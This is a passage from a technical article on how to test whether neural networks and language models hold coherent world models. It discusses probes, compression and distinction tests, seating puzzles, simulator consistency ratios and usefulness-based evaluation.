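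The network's design may make local rules hard to avoid. The obvious way to work out the board is to update it after every move, which takes up to 60 consecutive steps, but the network has only eight layers. A comment on the 2024 report adds that even an ordinary program for finding legal moves makes a long series of local checks. If those checks ran in parallel, they might look like a bag of heuristics, but they are an algorithm because a short description generates all of them.

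This suggests testing whether the network has a similar rule for every row, column and diagonal. If it does, a short description would cover all the rules, but if the rules differ from place to place, some will probably fail on rare boards. The 2024 team thought such boards might explain the network's few illegal moves but hadn't checked. It also couldn't rule out a single compact algorithm alongside the local rules.

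### Readable but unused

Probes can recover a good deal of information that a network doesn't use. The untrained Othello network rarely predicts a legal move, but its random weights preserve some information about the moves played. A two-layer probe identifies about 75% of board squares correctly, compared with 53% for always answering "empty".

Vafa and colleagues raise a related objection, that a probe can't show which version of the state the network uses if several can be read from the activations. *How GPT Learns Layer by Layer*, which compares linear probes with sparse autoencoders on Othello, likewise concludes that linear probes mainly detect features useful for classification.

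Edits are better evidence that a network uses the state, but they can fail even when it does. Spies and colleagues think this happened in earlier maze research. In a network like Stan, the direction a linear probe finds for a connection mixes that connection's own feature with the general semicolon feature, so an edit along that direction disturbs both.

A successful edit also doesn't show that every prediction depends on the state. Nanda and colleagues found that in the second half of the game, they could often read the correct legal moves from an earlier layer than the first one where the probe read all 64 squares correctly. The network may use a shortcut there, since few squares are empty and most of them are legal moves. Edits to the board still worked in these positions, with an average error of 0.11 compared with 1.99 without editing, so the network seems to use both the board and a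 shortcut.

### Used but not transferred

A network can also use a state to predict the next token but fail to use that state when extrapolating on a new task. Suppose a model of the five-position line stores the walker's position as a single number from 1 to 5. Its later layers can predict legal tokens just by checking whether this number is below 1.5, where L is illegal, or above 4.5, where R is illegal.

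A tester trains a new linear classifier on that number to label each position 0 or 1. The classifier can only split the line at one point, so it can produce just 10 of the 32 possible labellings. For example, it can't give 1 to positions 2 and 5 and 0 to the rest. If a second model stores the position as five separate on-off values, a linear classifier trained on those values could produce all 32. Both models use the correct state and make the same predictions, but a classifier trained on the first would often give neighbouring positions the same label, so the first model would get a lower D-IB.

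Fine-tuning the whole network could remove this limit, but only if there are enough examples to teach it a new arrangement of its activations. So even with random labels, how easily a network learns a task depends on how its activations are arranged.

This could explain some of the weak Othello results. Separate directions for the 64 squares suit questions about single squares, but a random label for each board depends on all the squares together. Nanda and colleagues' linear probes also needed about 100,000 training samples to converge, while each fine-tuned copy in the inductive bias probe gets 100 examples, which may be too few to make much use of a linearly readable board.

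### When a probe and a behavioural test disagree

A two-layer probe of the Othello network trained on championship games identifies 90.6% of squares correctly, but the network scored 0.00 on sequence compression. Both results can be right, because the probe's score is an average over squares, while a pair fails the compression test if even one continuation is inconsistent.

With 64 squares, an error rate of 9.4% means about six wrong squares per board. If the errors were independent, the probe would get the whole board right only 0.2% of the time. Real errors probably cluster, so it should get more boards fully right than that, but most boards would still contain mistakes. The compression test also used boards from random games, not championship ones.

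For the network trained on random games, however, the same calculation implies that a linear probe with 99.6% accuracy per square would get about 77% of boards completely right, while the network scored 0.98 on compression. Its predictions are more consistent than the probe's accuracy would suggest. The probe may make mistakes that the network's later layers don't.

### Many structures with the same predictions

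Even a perfect score on every test of next-token predictions wouldn't identify the structure inside a model. In *AI in a vat*, Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri (2025) study this problem for people who build simulated environments to test AI agents. They call any set of internal states a world model if it produces the right probabilities for what happens next, and ask how many different world models produce the same probabilities.

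On the five-position line, at least three do:

- The first has five states, one for each position.
- The second has nine states, which record the position and whether the walker has ever reached position 5.
- The third has a separate state for every possible sequence of tokens.

The extra information in the second and third models makes no difference to what can happen next, so no continuation distinguishes any of the three models from the others. Rosas and colleagues prove that the third kind of model, which remembers the whole history, is always available.

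A modeller can shrink a world model by merging states that give the same probabilities for the next outcome and for the merged state that follows. In the second model, "position 2, has reached 5" and "position 2, has not reached 5" can merge. Rosas and colleagues prove that if the states contain only information from the past, merging as far as possible always leads to the same smallest model, which has one state for each group of histories that give the same predictions about the future. On the line, these states are the five positions. The result resembles the Myhill-Nerode theorem, which groups histories by which continuations are legal rather than by how probable they are.

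Without the restriction to past information, merging states can end in different machines. For example, one machine might toss a fair coin at each step and report the result, while another tosses one step ahead and stores the result until the next step. Their outputs have the same distribution, so an observer can't tell the machines apart. The first machine needs only one state, but the second needs two, "heads next" and "tails next", which can't merge because they lead to different reports.

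A trained network computes its activations from past tokens, so the uniqueness result applies to it if its predictions are exact. In that case, its activations and the stored tokens must contain enough information to determine the smallest model's state. But they may also contain much more, arranged in any way, and the network may never compute that state at any one layer. Real networks' predictions aren't exact, so the result constrains their internals even less.

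An inductive test can still distinguish models that make identical predictions. After fine-tuning, a network with the nine-state model might give different labels to two walks that end at position 2 because only one of them passed through position 5.

Failing a test also doesn't show which structure a model has. Suppose a model permanently forbids "stay" once the walker has reached position 5. It would fail the compression test against the five positions, but its predictions would fit a nine-state automaton perfectly. The failure shows only that the five positions are the wrong description of this model. To find a better one, a tester has to propose another structure and test for it, as Vafa and colleagues did with next-token partitions.

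## What can the tests say about large language models, and is usefulness a better test?

Anyone who tests an Othello network knows what the states are, because the rules of Othello determine them. A large language model is trained on text about nearly everything, and nobody has a list of the states behind that text. Even in a narrow setting, one state can have many descriptions. In *Bridging the Agent-World Gap*, a survey of language models that simulate environments in text, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out that there is rarely a single correct description of what happens next.

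The owners of language models often don't reveal token probabilities, so a tester can't apply an acceptance threshold and has to question the model instead. The answers may depend on the wording of the question as well as on the state. Vafa and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Yan, Chen and Cho in which language models made inconsistent predictions about the same molecule when it was written in different notations. Language models are also trained on physics textbooks, so a correct answer about gravity may come from that training rather than from the data in the prompt.

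### Seating puzzles

A tester can get around the lack of agreed states by describing a small world with definite rules. Vafa and colleagues (2024) used a puzzle about three people and three seats. Each statement gives one fact, such as "Person A is sitting in seat 1" or "Person B is two seats away from Person C". There are six ways to seat three people, and the state is the set of arrangements that fit every statement so far. A further statement is legal if it fits at least one arrangement in that set. The puzzle is therefore a finite automaton with at most 63 states, one for each non-empty set of arrangements.

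If the three seats are in a row, "A is in seat 2" and "B is two seats away from C" lead to the same state, because both mean that A is in the middle and that B and C can be in either order. After either statement, "B is in seat 1" is legal but "C is in seat 2" is not.

Vafa and colleagues asked each model whether a further statement was possible, and let it reason in writing before it answered. To test compression, they picked 100 states, found two sets of statements leading to each, and tried five further statements. A pair of sets failed if the model accepted any of the five after one set but not after the other. To test distinction, they used statements that are legal from one state and illegal from another, and counted how often the model was right about both. They didn't measure distinction precision because it would have taken too many queries. Task accuracy is the share of puzzles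 the model solved when the statements left only one possible arrangement.

| Model | Task accuracy | Compression | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 (70B) | 0.77 | 0.08 | 0.42 |
| Llama-3 (8B) | 0.85 | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| Llama-3 (70B) | 0.98 | 0.25 | 0.57 |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 0.88 | 0.35 | 0.57 |
| Qwen 1.5 (72B) | 0.88 | 0.21 | 0.56 |
| Qwen 1.5 (110B) | 0.98 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| GPT-3.5 (turbo) | 0.83 | 0.33 | 0.18 |
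| GPT-4 | 1.00 | 0.21 | 0.56 |

Vafa and colleagues say in their main text that no compression score exceeded 0.40, but their table gives 0.53 for the larger Qwen model. That model passed the compression test more than twice as often as GPT-4 but solved slightly fewer puzzles, so task accuracy is a poor guide to consistency.

A model that flipped a coin for every answer would pass the compression test about 3% of the time and have a distinction recall of 0.25. Llama-2's compression score is not far above 3%, and GPT-3.5 and the small Llama-3 have a distinction recall below 0.25. GPT-4 did better than a coin on both tests. The compression test is strict because the two answers have to match for all five statements. If GPT-4's two answers agreed 73% of the time for each statement, independently of the others, it would pass 21% of the time, which is its actual score.

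Models might have produced some of the distinction results by misunderstanding the question. A model that took "possible" to mean "certain" would reject many legal statements. But if it did so every time, it would still pass the compression test, because what is certain also depends only on the state. The compression scores are therefore better evidence of inconsistency.

They don't show the cause, though. Random sampling can't be the cause, because the models always chose their most likely next token. But the two sets of statements differ in wording, so a model may have lost track of the arrangements or just reacted to a phrase. A useful control would be to paraphrase one set without changing its facts. If the answers changed as often as they do between the two original sets, wording would be the likely cause.

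Developers have since replaced all eight models. Vafa and colleagues tested newer ones in 2025, but on a different problem, so the seating scores don't show how the models of 2026 would do.

### Ten forces in a prompt

The newer test, in an appendix to the inductive-bias paper, used the reasoning models o3 (OpenAI), Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google). Vafa and colleagues couldn't fine-tune these proprietary models, and the full inductive bias probe would have been expensive, so they put the examples in the prompt and ran a single task.

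Each model received five simulated solar systems, with 450 positions of a planet orbiting a star. For ten of the positions, the prompt also gave the size of the gravitational force. The prompt labeled this number only as an "outcome," and the model had to predict the outcome at every position.

Most of the predictions were poor. Symbolic regression found simpler formulas for them than for the trained orbit model's predictions, but Vafa and colleagues caution that differences between the experiments, such as the smaller number of solar systems, may explain this.

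The planet's unknown mass can't account for a model's errors here, because one labelled point per solar system makes up for it. In the prompt that Vafa and colleagues published, the first labelled point has coordinates (−26.06, −7.01) and an outcome of about 0.0000291. Applying the inverse-square law to these numbers predicts the next labelled outcome to within 0.05%.

However, the same example is a weak test of the law. The planet's distance from the star falls only from 27.0 to 25.6 between the first position and the last, so the force rises by about 11%. It would rise by about 17% under an inverse-cube law, and linear interpolation between the labelled outcomes would work well in either case. A model could therefore succeed here without any physics. If it does badly, it has failed at a task easier than finding a law.

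Textbook knowledge makes the result even harder to interpret. A model could succeed by recognising the outcomes as forces and recalling Newton's law, while a model that knows the law could still fail because it didn't recognise the outcomes as forces or made mistakes while writing out 450 predictions. An invented law, such as an inverse-cube force, would be a cleaner test because reciting Newton's law would produce wrong answers, provided the planet's distance varied enough to tell the two laws apart. Asking for a formula as well as predictions would help to separate bad inferences from bad arithmetic.

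Like the seating puzzle, this experiment used models that their developers have since replaced. It was also a small test of those models, with only five solar systems and one kind of outcome.

### Language models as simulators

Researchers can train a general model to simulate one environment instead of asking what it has picked up from text. Each training example is a record of actions and their results, and the environment supplies the correct answers. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) describes such training as a way to improve a language model's predictions of what actions do.

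Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *From Word to World*, did this for five environments:

- ALFWorld is a text game about household tasks.
- SciWorld is a text game about science experiments.
- TextWorld is a collection of text adventures.
- WebShop is a simulated online shop.
- StableToolBench consists of calls to software tools.

For the first four environments, they had GPT-4o act as the agent and recorded 40,000 to 70,000 episodes in each. For StableToolBench, they used 160,000 existing examples. They then fine-tuned two small open models to predict the environment's next response from the actions and responses so far. In ALFWorld and SciWorld, these models also received a full description of the starting state.

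Accuracy here is the share of predictions that matched the true response exactly, including whether the task was complete. This is close to the next-token test, except that each prediction is a whole response. The table compares one of the small models, Qwen2.5-7B, with the much larger Claude Sonnet 4.5, which received only three examples in its prompt. The last column gives the average consistency ratio, a second measure.

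| Environment | Claude Sonnet 4.5, three examples | Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned | Consistency ratio, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 77% | 99.9% | 0.96 |
| SciWorld | 73% | 98.6% | 0.91 |
| TextWorld | 49% | 71% | 0.92 |
| WebShop | 57% | 79% | 0.67 |
| StableToolBench | 0% | 49% | – |

The TextWorld accuracies are probably too low, because exact matching penalises a correct response in different words.

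To measure the consistency ratio, Li and colleagues let an agent carry out a task inside the simulator, then replayed its actions in the real environment. The ratio is

$$\text{CR} = \frac{S_{\text{replay}}}{S_{\text{real}}},$$

where $S_{\text{replay}}$ is the success rate of the replayed actions and $S_{\text{real}}$ is the agent's success rate when it works in the real environment from the start. StableToolBench has no ratio because its tasks take only one step.

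This test is more demanding than testing single predictions, because the simulator has to continue from its own earlier responses. But the ratio can be high even when the simulator is often wrong. In SciWorld, an agent running on GPT-4-turbo succeeded in 50.0% of tasks inside the simulator, 36.6% on replay and 36.8% when it worked in the real environment. The ratio of the last two figures is 0.99. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* describes this ratio as the share of simulated successes that carry over to the real environment, but that share is at most 0.73 here (36.6/50.0), and for several agents the ratio exceeds 1, which a share cannot do.

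Li and colleagues conclude that well-trained simulators keep track of a coherent hidden state. High ratios support this only indirectly, since Li and colleagues don't run anything like a compression test. In ALFWorld, a tester could run such a test by finding two series of actions that leave a kitchen in the same condition and checking whether the simulator responds to later actions the same way after both. ALFWorld's rules are definite enough for this, although the tester would have to treat different wordings of the same response as equal.

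Their other experiments suggest where the simulators go wrong. In WebShop, supplying real search results at the start raised the ratio for a GPT-4o agent from 0.56 to nearly 1, so the main difficulty was apparently the shop's contents, which no model could work out from general rules. In ALFWorld, agents did about as well in the simulator as in the real environment, even with new layouts and types of room. This is evidence that the simulator had learned rules that apply across rooms. It isn't evidence that the simulator could work out a room's layout, because the description of the starting state includes the layout.

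The simulators were less reliable for agents that behaved differently from GPT-4o. With training data from GPT-4o alone, the ratio for GPT-4o-mini in SciWorld was only 0.49. An equal amount of data from four agents raised it to 0.81. GPT-4o-mini rarely succeeds in SciWorld, so this was a rise in the success rate on replay from only 6% to 10%. For the four agents that supplied no training data, the average success rate on replay barely changed.

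### The case for usefulness

In *World Models as an Intermediary between Agents and the Real World*, Yang (2026) argues that agents should do most of their learning inside world models because real experience can be too slow or too risky. Training a machine-learning model may take days, and checking a scientific result may take months. Agents that practise on a live computer account could spend someone's money or do other irreversible damage. For these purposes, a world model is good if agents that plan or train with it do well in reality.

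Judging a world model by usefulness also avoids the need for an agreed set of states, because a tester only has to know whether the agent succeeded. Unlike the compression test, it ignores errors that don't matter for the task. At 98.6% accuracy per response, the SciWorld simulator would get through a 30-step episode without an error only about 66% of the time if errors were independent. The average consistency ratio of 0.91 suggests that agents can often succeed despite such errors.

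Li and colleagues also tested usefulness directly. In WebShop, an agent can't undo a purchase, so they let agents simulate it first and buy only if the simulator predicted success. The table shows the share of tasks completed for different limits on the number of checks:

| Agent | No checks | Up to 2 | Up to 4 | Up to 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 17.7% | 33.3% | 27.1% | 25.6% |
| GPT-4o | 29.4% | 32.4% | 33.9% | 36.7% |
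| GPT-5 | 51.0% | 53.3% | 53.8% | 51.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 61.0% | 62.0% | 65.0% | 62.0% |

Every agent did better with the checks, but more checks weren't always better. Li and colleagues say this is because repeated checks lengthen the agent's record of the episode and change what it does next. The gains for the two strongest agents could be due to chance. Judging by the percentages, each agent was tested on about 200 tasks or fewer, so each rate has a standard error of at least 3.4 points.

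The simulators were also useful for training. In SciWorld, 1,000 successful episodes from the simulator trained an agent about as well as 1,000 real ones. In ALFWorld and SciWorld, agents that first learned to predict the environment's responses did better after reinforcement learning.

### What a usefulness score hides

The taxi networks would have done very well on a test of usefulness based on ordinary rides. The weakness of the two networks trained on shortest paths became obvious only when they had to handle detours. An average score on ordinary tasks doesn't show which unusual tasks a model will fail.

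The score also depends on which tasks the tester picks. If a model of the five-position line can't tell positions 2, 3 and 4 apart, an agent can still rely on it completely to reach the right end, by stepping right until R is no longer legal, but can't rely on it to stop at position 3. The model's score could therefore be perfect or terrible, depending on the mix of tasks. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* similarly reports that real language models that were good at checking plans weren't always good at making them.

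A poor score may also be due to the agent rather than the world model. According to the survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap*, some agents consult an available world model in fewer than 1% of episodes, so even a perfect one could hardly help them. The survey also covers Task2Quiz, a 2026 benchmark that scores an agent's success at tasks separately from its answers to questions about the environment. As tasks got harder, success fell sharply while the answers stayed about as good. This pattern better fits an agent that knows the environment but can't complete the task, though the survey takes it as a sign that agents can complete tasks without understanding the world. On either reading, success at tasks is a poor measure of what the agent knows.

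An agent can score well because the simulator is too easy. The survey describes a study that compared 451 real people with 31 language models playing the part of users. Many of the simulated users were too polite and forgiving, so an agent that does well with them may do worse with actual customers. Replaying an agent's actions in the real environment, as Li and colleagues did, guards against this error, but it isn't an option when the environment is a person who would have responded differently.

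An agent's behaviour changes as it learns in a simulator, so it may reach situations that the simulator's training data didn't cover. The simulator may be unreliable in those situations, even if it scored well before the agent began training.

### Writing the rules down

Having a language model write a program that simulates the environment makes its world model easier to check. A program with an explicit state is consistent by construction, because it allows the same continuations after any two series of actions that lead to the same stored state. The tester then only has to check whether the states and rules are correct.

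Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Text2World*, tested how well language models can turn descriptions of hundreds of planning problems into a formal language that specifies when each action is possible and what it changes. Reasoning models did best, but even the best of them had limited success. Newer models may do better.

A correct program wouldn't show what the language model has learned. The model might write correct rules for the seating puzzle and still give inconsistent answers to direct questions about the seats. But if an agent plans with the program instead of the language model's own predictions, only the program has to be right.

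### Choosing a test

Usefulness is the right test for an engineer choosing between two simulators for a known agent and a known set of tasks. The engineer should replay the agent's actions in the real environment, report results for each type of task separately, and include some unusual conditions, like the detours in the taxi experiment.

Transductive tests are better for finding where a simulator will break. A failed compression test yields two histories that lead to the same state and a continuation that the model accepts after only one of them, which gives the engineer a specific fault to investigate. These tests require someone to define the states, which is possible for seating puzzles, household games and many software tools, but not for open conversation.

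An inductive test makes sense when nobody knows yet what the tasks will be. For language models, the tester should use invented rules that no textbook contains and word each problem in several ways.

These choices matter most when an agent can't undo a mistake. A simulator that checks purchases may raise the overall success rate and still approve the wrong item whenever a product comes in two sizes. The average success rate wouldn't show this fault, but a tester could find it by comparing predictions for orders that differ only in size.
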